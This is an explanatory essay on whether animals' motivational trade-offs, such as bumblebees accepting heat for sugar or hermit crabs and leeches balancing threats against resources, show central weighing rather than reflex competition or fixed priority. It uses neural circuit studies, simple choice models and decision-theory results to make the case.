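# What distinguishes flexible motivational trade-offs from fixed priority and reflex competition

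## What a motivational trade-off is and why it is taken as a sign of consciousness

An animal makes a motivational trade-off when it weighs two or more conflicting motivations at the time of acting, such as when it decides how much heat to bear for sweeter food or how much food to give up for safety. Some biologists and philosophers treat this behaviour as evidence of consciousness, because an animal that weighs a harm against a reward may do so by feeling the harm as bad and the reward as good. But an animal can also settle a conflict by letting one reflex suppress another, or by always serving the same goal first, and the resulting behaviour can look the same to an observer.

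In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues let single bumblebees forage in an arena with four feeders. Two held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked by a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful. When the unheated feeders were just as sweet, the share of feeding visits that went to the heated pair fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The weaker the sugar in the unheated feeders, the more the bees fed at the heated ones.

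If a bee in this experiment drinks at a hot 40% feeder while a cool 10% feeder stands nearby, that single choice fits three accounts. Under reflex competition, heat drives withdrawal, sugar drives feeding, and a strong sugar signal inhibits the withdrawal, without any evaluation of outcomes. Under fixed priority, sugar always comes first, and temperature matters only between equally sweet feeders. The bee may also be weighing the extra sugar against the heat, in which case it would have chosen the cool feeder if the difference in sugar had been small enough or the plate hot enough.

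The full experiment counts against some simpler explanations. If bees always put sugar first, every bee would go to the hot feeder whenever it was even slightly sweeter. The shares that Gibbons and colleagues measured changed gradually instead, although the average would also change gradually if each bee switched abruptly at a different point. The bees also seem to have chosen before they felt the heat or tasted the sugar. Landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 in the first foraging trip to 1.09 in the last, which suggests that the bees had learned to go by colour or position. Competition between responses to heat and sugar that a bee is already sensing cannot explain where it decides to land, but a learned habit still could.

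### The terms

Consciousness here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. Browning and Birch (2022) point out in *Animal sentience* that writers use the word "sentience" both for this capacity in general and, more narrowly, for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The narrower sense is the one that matters for trade-offs. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, so an animal that is sentient in the narrower sense has valenced experiences, such as pain, hunger or comfort.

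Nociception is the detection of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to, and it need not involve any feeling. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, explains that specialised receptors called nociceptors trigger a reflex that quickly pulls all or part of the body away without any decision in the brain. In humans, nociceptors also connect to the brain, where further circuits generate the unpleasant experience of pain. Because most animals have nociceptors, a flinch alone is weak evidence that an animal feels pain.

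*When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions*, a study of foraging in wasps, defines motivation as a variable that energises, directs and selects an action, and adds that nobody can observe it directly. This definition does not require motivation to be felt. Bees that receive an unexpected drop of sugar become readier to try ambiguous options, and *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests calling this a rise in appetite rather than an emotion, at least until better experiments exist. Affect is a general word for positive and negative states that influence behaviour. Browning and Birch note that some human affect appears to be unconscious, so evidence that an animal evaluates something as bad is not yet evidence that it feels bad.

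### Trade-offs made by selection, by development and by the animal

Trade-offs occur throughout biology, and nobody counts all of them as signs of sentience. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) distinguish trade-offs that an animal makes itself from those that have been made for it.

Natural selection makes many trade-offs. A body plan balances mobility, robustness and food requirements, and the individual does not choose that balance. Selection can also make trade-offs between mental abilities. Chickadee populations in harsh climates, for example, appear to have gained better spatial memory but lost some cognitive flexibility in exchange.

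Development settles other trade-offs early in an animal's life. Zebra finch parents give a particular call to their eggs in the last days before hatching, when the day's maximum temperature rises above 26 °C. In *Prenatal acoustic communication programs offspring for high posthatching temperatures in a songbird*, Mariette and Buchanan incubated eggs at one standard temperature and played them either this call or an ordinary contact call. Chicks that had heard the heat call were lighter in hotter nests, while the others were heavier. Chicks that had heard the heat call were also more likely to call while begging if their nest had been hot. The weight adjustment seems to be beneficial, since females that had been light in hot nests, or heavy in cool ones, raised more young in their first breeding season. But this response was set up inside the egg, so the chick does not have to represent the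 advantages of being large and the dangers of overheating, let alone compare them.

The parasitoid wasp is a more difficult case, because the wasp does act in real time. A female parasitoid lays her eggs in or on other insects, such as caterpillars or aphids, which occur in patches. As she uses up the hosts on one patch her success there slows, and at some point she would do better to leave, at the price of a search for the next patch. Wajnberg (2006), in *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*, reviews the standard model of the problem, the marginal value theorem. In the simplest version all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the number of offspring gained after time t on a patch, and T the travel time between patches. The long-run rate of gain is

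R = g(t) / (T + t),

and it is highest at the time t for which

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

The wasp should leave a patch when her current rate of gain has dropped to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. She should therefore stay longer when travel takes longer and, where patches differ, longer on the better ones. Most of the experiments Wajnberg collects agree with the prediction about patch quality.

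To apply the theorem directly, a wasp would need to know the average rate for her whole habitat. Wajnberg thinks it unrealistic to expect such calculations and looks for simple, robust rules that lead to roughly the same behaviour. Early proposals had the wasp leave after attacking a fixed number of hosts, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without success. The last rule alone produces much of the same behaviour. Suppose a wasp leaves after ten minutes without finding a host. Each new host restarts the clock, so she stays a long time on a crowded patch and soon leaves a poor one. She therefore stays longer where staying is worth more, without comparing the patch with any other.

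Under other rules, the wasp's tendency to stay declines until it reaches a threshold and the wasp leaves. Each egg laid raises or lowers that tendency. *The effect of temperature on host patch exploitation by an egg parasitoid* examined a species in which each egg laid made departure more likely, which is thought to suit a habitat where patches are similar. Brown and Birch cite a rule of this kind, in which the probability of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met. They regard such rules as specialised and probably inflexible products of selection that don't require the wasp to feel that a patch is good or bad.

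The wasp is harder to classify. Brown and Birch grant that a wasp could in principle solve the problem through a growing urge to move on, and some biologists describe certain leaving rules in terms of the wasp's "motivation" to stay. Females of one species also search longer on a new patch if it contains a material on which they have succeeded before, according to *The Drosophila‐parasitizing wasp Leptopilina heterotoma*. Whether a trade-off counts as motivational therefore depends on the mechanism, whatever biologists call it. Brown and Birch reserve the term for behaviour that plausibly results from representing options and balancing them, as part of the process that produces the act. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings could help to settle a conflict only in such cases, because only then is the conflict still open when the animal acts.

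### From the behaviour to experience

Researchers' argument for treating trade-offs as evidence of consciousness can be put in three steps. The behaviour is flexible, this kind of flexibility requires a central evaluation of the options, and central evaluation makes experience more likely. Critics dispute all three steps.

Elwood's case for flexibility starts from the premise that a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells, received small electric shocks inside their shells, with the voltage raised in steps. The voltage at which a crab first flinched did not depend on the species of shell, and the flinch looked like a reflex. But crabs left a preferred type of shell at 17.7 V on average, compared with 14.99 V for a less preferred one. In another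 experiment, 41% of crabs left their shells when they smelled a predator, compared with 80% of those that smelled something harmless and 95% of those with no added smell. Elwood concludes that abandoning the shell is a decision that takes into account what the crab stands to lose by leaving.

That conclusion depends on a rather rigid idea of what a reflex is. The neurogeneticist Brembs objects that other needs can alter a response without any weighing. On his account, a worm that appears to weigh its hunger against the risk of drying out is using a single inhibitory synapse. In courting fruit flies, rising dopamine activity progressively suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a fly that keeps courting despite danger may barely detect it. Elwood's comparison is good evidence against a reflex that never varies, but weaker evidence against gating, in which an internal state or another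 stimulus strengthens or weakens a reflex.

The bee experiments better support the claim that evaluation is central, since a choice guided by learned colours has to involve the brain. Brown and Birch think this is enough to refute the old view of insects as reflex machines. But they also discuss the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. It will cross a harmful chemical barrier to reach the smell of food, and does so more readily when the smell is stronger or the barrier weaker. In some cases the circuit responsible needs only two sensory neurons and one neuron that receives their signals. The circuit sums attractive and aversive inputs, and there is no sign that the worm represents the food itself or anything else at a distance. Behaviour that varies with both reward and harm may therefore require very little that could be called evaluation.

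The step from evaluation to experience has the least direct evidence. Its best-known defence comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who proposed that pleasure is a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare needs as different as warmth and food. In his view, a rat in the cold keeps drinking a sweet liquid for as long as the experience feels good on balance. Simon Brown, in an earlier commentary, doubted that even humans have such a currency, and suggested that pain may instead capture attention and make it harder to consider anything else. Another difficulty is that brains integrate a great deal of information unconsciously, and Brown and Birch give the examples of the early stages of vision and the cerebellum's control of posture.

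They go on to list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve sentience and three of which do not. An animal might compare several feelings at once, for example, or it might follow habits shaped by a reward signal that it never feels. How much the behaviour counts as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between such possibilities:

odds of sentience after the observation = odds before × P(behaviour if sentient) / P(behaviour if not sentient).

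If an animal without feelings would be just as likely to show the behaviour, the fraction equals one and the observation is not evidence either way. Brown and Birch judge that trade-offs are not strong evidence in isolation but can add to a larger case when they have the right features. Reviews of animal sentience use them as one criterion among several, and a related property, flexible response to competing goals, is among the indicators of consciousness proposed for AI systems.

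### Four proposed marks of flexibility

Much then turns on which features are the right ones. There are four main candidates:

- Graded balancing: when a cost or reward changes in small steps, the animal's choices shift by degrees.
- Sensitivity to internal state: hunger, thirst or fatigue changes how much the animal will bear for the same reward.
- Response to new costs: the animal adjusts to a cost for which neither evolution nor training has supplied a ready response.
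- Dependence on context: the animal treats the same two options differently when its surroundings change or when a further option appears.

The four marks are not equally easy to study. An experimenter can vary a voltage or a sugar concentration in steps and make an animal hungry by withholding food, but a deterrent that is new to both the animal and its ancestors is harder to arrange. Ease of testing is a poor guide to a mark's relevance to consciousness, however. *C. elegans* makes a graded trade-off between a smell and a barrier, and is more likely to cross the barrier after a few hours without food, so it already shows the two marks that are easiest to measure. The remaining question is which of the four any theory of consciousness gives a reason to look for, and which researchers use mainly because they are easy to test.

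## How competing reflexes settle a conflict

The physiologist Charles Sherrington gave the classic account of how reflexes compete. Much of his evidence came from "spinal" dogs, in which he had cut the spinal cord so the brain could no longer influence the hind legs. These dogs could still scratch, step and pull a foot away from harm. When two of those movements conflicted, the spinal cord determined which one occurred without input from the brain.

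### The final common path

Sherrington (1906), in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, called the motor neurons that make a muscle contract the final common path, because signals from many parts of the body have to pass through them to reach the muscle. He estimated that in humans about five times as many nerve fibres carry signals into the central nervous system as carry them out, so the incoming pathways have to share the outgoing ones. "Allied" reflexes use the same motor neurons to the same effect, and their effects add up. For example, two irritations close together on a dog's shoulder reinforce each other's effect on scratching, but less so as the distance between them grows. "Antagonistic" reflexes need the same neurons for different movements, so they can only take turns.

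Scratching and withdrawal are antagonistic in this sense. Irritating the skin of the shoulder makes the hind leg on that side scratch, with the flexor muscles contracting about four times a second. A stimulus that threatens to damage the hind foot makes the same muscles contract steadily and draw the foot up. Sherrington irritated the shoulder and kept doing so while he stimulated the foot. The scratching stopped while the leg stayed bent, and it returned soon after the foot stimulus ended. He saw no compromise between the two movements. Often a foot stimulus that barely produced a withdrawal stopped the scratching.

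Scratching can also suppress withdrawal, so the inhibition is mutual. Which reflex wins depends partly on the strength of each and partly on what has just happened. A reflex that has been running for some time tires and is replaced by a fresh one. The motor neurons resist fatigue. The tiring happens in the pathways that compete for them, so a rival reflex can still use the muscle at full strength. Strength also determines whether two reflexes compete, since a strong reflex of the tail stops the hind legs from stepping but a weak one does not.

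Reflexes to harmful stimuli usually dominate. Sherrington described the receptors that trigger the dominant reflexes as those that, considered as sense organs, produce strongly pleasant or unpleasant sensations. Yet withdrawal displaces scratching even in a spinal cord disconnected from the brain. An animal that stops everything else to protect an injured foot may well be in pain, but this priority is poor evidence of it.

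### The feeding leech

Sherrington could only guess at what happened where the pathways met. Researchers have traced a similar conflict in the medicinal leech to particular synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. Touching a leech near its tail usually makes it swim or crawl away, and touching it near the head makes it shorten. These responses largely disappear while it feeds. Gaudry and Kristan (2012) point out in *Decision Points* that a leech may go a year or more between meals, and that hungry leeches feed readily even after extensive dissection.

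Pressure on a leech's skin excites sensory neurons called P cells, which pass the signal to the neurons that produce escape movements. In experiments published in 2009, Gaudry and Kristan recorded from these connections in partly dissected leeches that could still feed. During feeding, the P cells produced weaker responses in the neurons they connect to, sometimes less than half the normal size.

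The researchers made a P cell fire twice, half a second apart, to find out which side of the synapse had changed. If the receiving neuron had become less sensitive, both responses should have shrunk in the same proportion. If the P cell was releasing less of its chemical transmitter, it would have had more left for the second signal, so the second response should have shrunk less. The second response did shrink less, which indicates that the change was in the P cell's terminals. Adding serotonin had the same effect, and a drug that blocks serotonin reversed the effect, but the neurons that supply the serotonin have not been identified.

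The rest of the escape circuit still works during a meal. When Gaudry and Kristan injected current into cell 204, a neuron that triggers swimming and lies two synapses beyond the P cells, the rear of the leech swam while its front end kept feeding. A touch therefore causes no escape because its signal fades at the first synapse, before it could be compared with the value of the meal.

To an observer, this looks like fixed priority, with food always ahead of safety. The order seems to depend on a species' diet. Three blood-feeding species suppressed their responses to touch during meals, while three carnivorous species did not. In the pond snail, safety comes ahead of food. *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen’s Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* identifies a neuron that responds to touch by activating withdrawal and inhibiting feeding.

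Simple inhibition can also come in degrees in the leech. A full leech swims less, and Gaudry and Kristan reproduced this by injecting saline into the gut. The more they stretched the animal, the fewer swimming strokes it made, probably because stretch receptors in the body wall inhibit the circuit that sustains swimming. Well-fed leeches also ignore warm objects that would attract hungry ones, but they start feeding again if a researcher drains the blood from their gut.

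### The worm and the barrier

The nematode *C. elegans* faces a more finely balanced conflict. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans* (2016), Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues let worms choose whether to reach the source of a food odour by crossing a barrier that threatened to dry them out. The barrier in such experiments is often concentrated fructose, though other researchers have used copper, which is toxic.

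Sensory neurons called ASH detect the barrier and promote turning back. Another pair, AWA, detects diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food, and promotes moving forward. The signals converge on other neurons, including one called RIM. RIM releases tyramine, a chemical that reaches ASH without passing through a synapse and makes it respond more strongly. In a well-fed worm, this creates a feedback loop in which ASH excites RIM and RIM's tyramine slowly strengthens the signal from ASH, so the worm tends to retreat.

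Food deprivation suppresses this loop, and hungry worms are more willing to cross. It also acts more directly on the senses. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* found that fasting weakened ASH's response to glycerol, another substance used as a barrier, and strengthened AWA's response to diacetyl. A gut infection could override the effect of hunger by acting on serotonin signals elsewhere in the circuit, without further changing either response.

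A simplified model shows why such a circuit can look as if it is weighing things up. Let O be the strength of the odour and B the strength of the barrier, and let a and b be the worm's sensitivity to each. Then

P(cross) = F(aO − bB),

where F rises smoothly from 0 to 1, because neural signals vary from moment to moment and the same worm will not always do the same thing. If an experimenter strengthens the odour in small steps, the share of worms that cross rises in small steps. Each extra unit of barrier takes b/a extra units of odour to offset, so b/a is an exchange rate. Hunger lowers b and raises a, and the hungry worm accepts more danger for the same smell.

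The real circuit probably doesn't simply add its inputs. A conference abstract in WormBase, a database of nematode research, reports simulations that ruled out linear addition in RIM and fitted something closer to a coincidence detector, which responds when signals arrive together. But with any smoothly varying response, reflex competition can produce both graded balancing and sensitivity to hunger, so an animal that shows both may be doing nothing more than that.

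### What the worm's circuit lacks

Brown and Birch think the important difference between the worm and animals such as bees is what their nervous systems represent. The worm responds to chemicals that are reaching it now, and its circuit does not represent the food beyond the barrier or the risk of drying out. Hermit crabs, by contrast, judge a shell by features such as its weight, fit and colour, and can draw on memory as well as sight and touch.

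The worm does represent its own condition, in the sense that a fuel gauge represents the level in a tank. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a review, describes high tyramine as representing a well-fed state. Brown and Birch want more than this. They want information from many sources to be combined into an overall evaluation and connected to things in the world around the animal. They illustrate the difference with examples but do not define the exact boundary. They also allow that *C. elegans* may be capable of some spatial learning, in which case the worm might need reclassifying.

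One way to test for such representations is to remove the stimuli and see whether the trade-off persists. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*. Bees first learned which colours went with heat and with strong or weak sugar. The experimenters then offered them unheated feeders that held only water. The bees' preferences resembled those they had shown when the heat and sugar were present. A contest between a heat reflex and a sugar reflex cannot explain this, since neither stimulus was there to trigger a reflex. With only ten bees, though, the lack of a significant difference between the two sets of choices is weak evidence that they were the same.

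### Brembs's objection

In his commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience, Brembs objects to treating the worm's behaviour as a trade-off. He contrasts a "molar" description of behaviour, such as "the worm weighs hunger against the risk of drying out", with an "elemental" description in terms of neurons, and argues that the elemental account discredits the molar one. He expects the same problem to arise in other animals as neurobiologists map more circuits, which would put any criterion based on classifying behaviour at risk. Brembs summarises the worm's trade-off as a single inhibitory synapse, but the loop that Ghosh and colleagues found strengthens a signal and works outside synapses. Still, a very small circuit explains the behaviour.

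Brembs's main example in *what is a decision* (2024) is the courting fruit fly. If a male sees a looming shadow early in courtship, he stops courting and freezes or tries to escape. Later in courtship, he ignores the same shadow. This looks like a sensible trade-off, because the chance of mating improves as courtship advances and so justifies more risk. He explains that visual neurons called LC16 respond to the threat and, through other neurons that release serotonin, inhibit the P1 neurons that promote courtship. As mating approaches, a group of dopamine neurons becomes steadily more active and inhibits LC16, so that LC16 no longer responds to the shadow and the male keeps courting. Carolina Rezaval and colleagues, who discovered this mechanism, call it a filter that reduces the perception of threat and compare it to "love blindness".

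Brembs asks where the decision is if only one option gets through. A person choosing between red and white wine in this way would be choosing between a full glass and an empty one. He admits that the fly case is less clear, because LC16 neurons are not sensory neurons. The fly may still see the shadow but not treat it as a threat.

Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not rule out a decision, because all behaviour has a circuit. A person who compares two job offers for a week does so with neurons, and a complete map of them would not show that no comparison took place. Whether there was a decision depends on what the circuit computes. But Brembs also argues from the leech's wiring that the touch signal fades before anything could compare it with the meal. That is a claim about what the circuit computes, and it seems to be correct.

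The reply is stronger for the fly. Brembs describes the male's persistence as "recalibrated valuation rather than a weighed decision", but we would expect a change in how much a threat counts if the animal's weights depend on its state. In the simple model above, suppose a filter multiplies the danger signal B by g before the comparison, so that the signal contributes b × g × B. Halving g has exactly the same effect on the choice as halving b, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether the animal has blocked part of the signal or given it less weight.

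Other behaviour may separate the two, because a filter close to the senses weakens a signal for every purpose, while a lower weight in one comparison leaves it available for others. In the leech, feeding greatly reduces local bending away from a touch, even though this bending would not seem to interfere with feeding. A general filter would produce this effect, although Gaudry and Kristan note that feeding might also need the neurons involved in bending.

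A filter also would not show that an animal feels nothing. Mammals inhibit pain signals as they enter the spinal cord, partly with serotonin, and a mouse becomes less sensitive to pain when a cat is present. Brown and Birch's possible mechanisms include one in which motivations compete before any of them becomes conscious and only the winner is felt, and an unconscious version of the same process. If Brembs is right about a particular circuit, the trade-off is no longer evidence of weighing in that animal, but this does not settle whether the animal is sentient.

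Brembs's prediction that other cases will turn out the same way is harder to assess. He accepts that flies choosing between light and dark do seem to have two real options, so he does not think every apparent choice is an illusion. For bees and hermit crabs, researchers have no circuit map comparable to the worm's, and the argument that these animals weigh their options still depends on behavioural tests that a simple filter would fail.

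## Fixed priority, fixed weights and weights that depend on state

We can describe the choices of the leech and the worm with rules even if we know nothing about their circuits. The feeding leech puts food before safety, while the worm weighs food against danger, with weights that change with hunger. Such a rule predicts what the animal will choose but doesn't specify how its nervous system makes the choice, so very different mechanisms can produce choices that fit the same rule.

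### One choice under three rules

Suppose an animal chooses between two feeders. Let s be a feeder's sugar concentration in per cent, and h how many degrees the feeder is above a comfortable temperature. Feeder A is 10 degrees too hot, and the experimenter varies its sugar concentration. Feeder B is at a comfortable temperature and always holds 20% sugar.

Under fixed weighting, the animal adds up goods and costs at an exchange rate that never changes. Let the value of a feeder be

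V = s − 1.5h.

Feeder A is then worth s − 15 and feeder B is worth 20, so the animal chooses A when A's sugar is above 35%. The exchange rate is 1.5 percentage points of sugar per degree.

Under state-dependent weighting, the exchange rate changes with the animal's internal condition. If hunger doubles the weight on sugar, the value becomes

V = 2s − 1.5h.

When the animal is hungry, A is worth 2s − 15 and B is worth 40, so it switches to A above 27.5% sugar. It will accept an extra degree of heat for 0.75 percentage points more sugar, half the increase it required when well fed. "Fixed" here means the same in every state, since one could otherwise add hunger to the formula as a third input and call the enlarged formula fixed.

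Fixed priority is also called lexical or lexicographic priority because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If heat has priority, the animal compares sugar only when the feeders are equally hot, so it never chooses A, the hotter feeder, however sweet A is. If sugar has priority, it chooses A whenever A is sweeter than B, however hot A is.

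| Rule | Well-fed animal chooses A | Hungry animal chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighting | above 35% sugar | above 35% sugar |
| State-dependent weighting | above 35% sugar | above 27.5% sugar |
| Fixed priority, heat first | never | never |
| Fixed priority, sugar first | above 20% sugar | above 20% sugar |

In research on human judgement, the best-known version of fixed priority is called Take the Best. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) defines it as comparing two options on the most reliable cue and going on to the next cue only if they tie. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so if temperature is the first cue, a feeder that is half a degree too hot loses just as one that is 10 degrees too hot does. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) puts this rule at one end of a range and a full weighted sum at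 the other. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, lies between them. An animal that tallies would have to guess between a sweeter A and a cooler B, since each wins on one cue.

Priority rules can also let several considerations share a rank. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) describes such rules, which match Take the Best when every consideration has its own rank. An animal using such a rule could put safety first and rank food and water equally below it.

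### Debreu's result

Both weighting rules give each feeder a number, and the animal picks the feeder with the higher one. Economists call a function that assigns such numbers a utility function. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function exists for a lexical order over two continuous quantities.

Suppose there were a utility function for an animal that puts heat first. At any given temperature, the animal prefers a feeder with 40% sugar to one with 10%, so the function must give the first a higher number than the second. The gap between those numbers contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). At a slightly cooler temperature, the animal prefers either feeder to both feeders at the warmer one, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one and contains a different fraction. Each temperature therefore needs its own fraction. But temperatures on a continuous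 scale are uncountable, while fractions can be counted off one by one, so there are too few fractions and the utility function cannot exist.

This result shows exactly how fixed priority conflicts with a common currency such as Cabanac's pleasure. If heat and sugar vary continuously, no single scale of real numbers can reproduce a strict priority of one over the other.

Lexical preferences can still be simple to describe. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, points out that two utility functions used in sequence are enough for two goods. Here, the first would rank feeders by temperature, and the second would rank tied feeders by sugar. He also shows that a sequence of yes-or-no questions can reproduce any preference that has a utility function. For the well-fed animal in the example, the questions would take the form "Is s − 1.5h at least 20?", with a different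 number in place of 20 each time, and the first question with different answers for two feeders would determine the choice. An animal can therefore go through criteria in order and still weigh heat against sugar. Heat-first choice is a fixed priority because its first criterion depends on heat alone.

### Why finite data cannot establish strict priority

No experiment can test every temperature. Suppose the experimenter varies heat in steps of 5 degrees and sugar between 10% and 40%, and the animal uses the fixed rule V = s − wh. Sugar can then raise V by at most 30 points, and each step of heat lowers V by 5w points. If w is greater than 6, one step of heat outweighs any difference in sugar. The animal always chooses the cooler feeder, and the sweeter one when the temperatures are equal, as an animal with heat-first priority would.

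Smaller temperature steps let an experimenter distinguish more weights from strict priority, but never all of them. If R is the range of sugar and d the smallest step in heat, every weight above R/d produces the same choices as strict priority. Halving the step to 2.5 degrees raises this limit from 6 to 12, so the choices of an animal with a weight of 8 would now show that it weighs heat against sugar, but those of an animal with a weight of 15 would not. Animals also cannot detect arbitrarily small differences in temperature, so above some weight they behave just as they would under strict priority.

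The psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out the general condition for cues with two possible values, such as yes and no. A set of weights is noncompensatory if each weight is greater than the sum of all the weights after it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The cue with weight 8 outweighs the other three combined, whose weights total 7. A chooser who adds up these weights will always agree with one who uses Take the Best and consults the cues in the same order.

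A priority rule can be sensible for someone who never faces close comparisons, because they lose little by following it. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that the rule's rigidity is unreasonable mainly at the margin, for example when it rejects a phone with a much better camera because it costs slightly more. An animal whose feeding sites are either safe or very dangerous could likewise put safety first without losing anything. An observer who watched it only in that habitat could not tell whether it was weighing safety against food.

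A finding that an animal "always" serves one goal first therefore applies only to the range tested. For example, *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* describes an experiment in which 16 pond snails went without food for two days and then received a continuous supply of sugar solution. A touch to the head region stopped their biting movements, which resumed afterwards. The snails were hungry and the food stimulus was strong, but the result fits a very heavy weight on danger as well as it fits strict priority. One reliable case in which the lower-ranked good wins, however, is enough to refute strict priority. The bumblebees' gradual shift between feeders already refutes a rule that puts sugar first.

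### Three tests

To separate fixed priority from weighting, the experimenter must test whether enough of the lower-ranked good can ever override the higher-ranked one. Animals make mistakes, so an occasional visit to the hot feeder proves little. *Closing the Loop* accounts for this by adding a lapse rate, a fixed probability that the chooser guesses. If an animal puts avoiding heat first and guesses on 10% of trials, it will choose the hot feeder, A, on 5% of trials whether A holds 25% sugar or 40%. If it instead weighs heat against sugar, it should choose A more often as A gets sweeter.

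A second test is whether the effects of heat and sugar add. In the simple formula they do, so it always takes 15 more points of sugar to offset 10 degrees of heat, whether feeder B holds 10% or 20%. A real animal may care less about each extra point as food gets sweeter, so the number of points needed could vary even if the effects still add on a suitable scale. Comparing two rises in temperature avoids this problem. Suppose that rises from 0 to 10 degrees and from 10 to 18 degrees each cancel an improvement in sugar from 20% to 35%. If the effects add, the two rises are equally bad, so both must also cancel any other improvement that either one cancels, such as from 35% to 52%. If only one does, heat and sugar interact, and no change of scale will make their effects add. This could happen if very sweet food distracted the animal from the heat.

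The third test is whether the animal's state changes the exchange rate, which is easy to confuse with other effects of hunger. Suppose hunger adds the same amount k to the value of both feeders:

V = s − 1.5h + k.

When the animal compares A with B, k cancels, so the animal still switches at 35%. It may visit both feeders more often, because feeding has become more attractive than staying away, but its choice between them doesn't change. An increase in feeding therefore gives no information about the exchange rate.

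Hunger might also double both weights. The switch would again stay at 35%, but an animal that makes errors would change its choices more sharply around that point because the differences in value would be larger. The switching point moves only when the ratio of the weights changes. Either halving the weight on heat or doubling the weight on sugar moves it to 27.5%, so the switching point alone cannot show whether a hungry animal values food more or minds heat less.

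### Guppies and motivational isoclines

Biologists were measuring related trade-offs long before anyone proposed them as evidence of sentience. In 1955 Gerard Baerends and colleagues published a study of courting male guppies. A male's dark markings change with his readiness to court, so the researchers used his colour pattern to measure his internal state. They used the female's size to measure the external stimulus, since larger females attract males more. They then recorded which combinations of the two produced each of several displays. In the most intense, the sigmoid display, the male bends his body into an S. A male with little readiness to court performed it only for a large female, while a highly motivated male would perform it for a smaller one.

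The combinations that produce the same display form a curve. David McFarland and Richard Sibly called such curves motivational isoclines in their 1975 paper *The behavioural final common path*, whose title includes Sherrington's phrase "final common path". An isocline joins all combinations of internal and external factors that give the same tendency to act, as a contour line joins points of equal height.

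The slope of an isocline is the exchange rate between sugar and heat. For the well-fed animal at the feeders, equally good combinations lie on the lines s = 1.5h + c, where c differs for each line. Hunger reduces the slope to 0.75. An animal with strict heat-first priority has no isoclines, because any difference in heat or sugar makes one feeder better than the other.

The guppy curves are bowed, as they would be if readiness and female size multiplied each other. Readiness would then act as a weight on female size, just as hunger acts as a weight on sugar in the state-dependent rule. But logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so plotting the same data on logarithmic scales makes the curves straight, as they would be if the two added. Neither colour pattern nor attractiveness has a natural unit that would favour one scale over the other. The shape of a single curve therefore can't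 show whether an internal state changes the weight of a stimulus or adds to its effect. The curves also describe what it takes to produce one display, which is simpler than a choice between conflicting goals.

### The sea slug's changing priorities

Studies of *Pleurobranchaea californica*, a predatory sea slug, have found evidence for both a fixed hierarchy and flexible weighing. Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues (2012), in *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*, trace this research to the early 1970s, when Davis and Mpitsos recognised the slug's value for studying how animals choose between behaviours. Researchers presented the stimuli for two behaviours at once. When an upside-down slug received squid extract, it fed instead of righting itself. Feeding also took precedence over withdrawing the head and over mating, and mating did not suppress feeding.

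The review *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes the hierarchy that researchers inferred, in which escape swimming took priority over feeding, and feeding over withdrawal. In this hierarchy, each behaviour had command-like neurons that produced it and inhibited competing behaviours. This looks like fixed priority implemented by the kind of inhibition that Sherrington described.

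The priority of feeding over withdrawal became less clear when experimenters varied the strength of both stimuli over a wide range. In 32 slugs, more intense feeding suppressed withdrawal more strongly, but more intense withdrawal also reduced feeding. This graded, mutual inhibition had looked like a one-way ranking in the earlier choice tests.

Hunger can reverse the slug's response to food. Gillette, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail*, found that as slugs became fuller, they needed a more concentrated food stimulus before they would bite. The concentration at which food made them turn away was low and did not change. A full slug would therefore avoid a food stimulus that a hungry one would attack. Once the stimulus was strong enough to start active feeding, avoidance stopped.

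Hunger has a large effect on how strong a food stimulus the slug needs before it bites. Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014), in *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision*, measured this threshold by squirting food solutions onto the sensory flap at the front of the head, each ten times as strong as the last, until the slug extended its proboscis and bit. After eight slugs had eaten until they stopped by themselves, their thresholds were on average 100 times higher than before the meal. The researchers then injected four of these slugs with a substance that the body turns into serotonin, and their thresholds fell back to the earlier level, although their stomachs were still visibly full. According to *A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates*, thresholds can differ a millionfold between a ravenous slug and a sated one.

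These findings rule out a fixed order in which feeding always takes priority over avoidance. They could still be explained by a switch between two fixed orders, with food first when the slug is hungry and safety first when it is full. But partly fed slugs avoid weak food stimuli and attack strong ones, so the strength of the food signal affects the choice within a single state. Together with the mutual inhibition between feeding and withdrawal, this favours some form of weighing over a switch between strict priorities.

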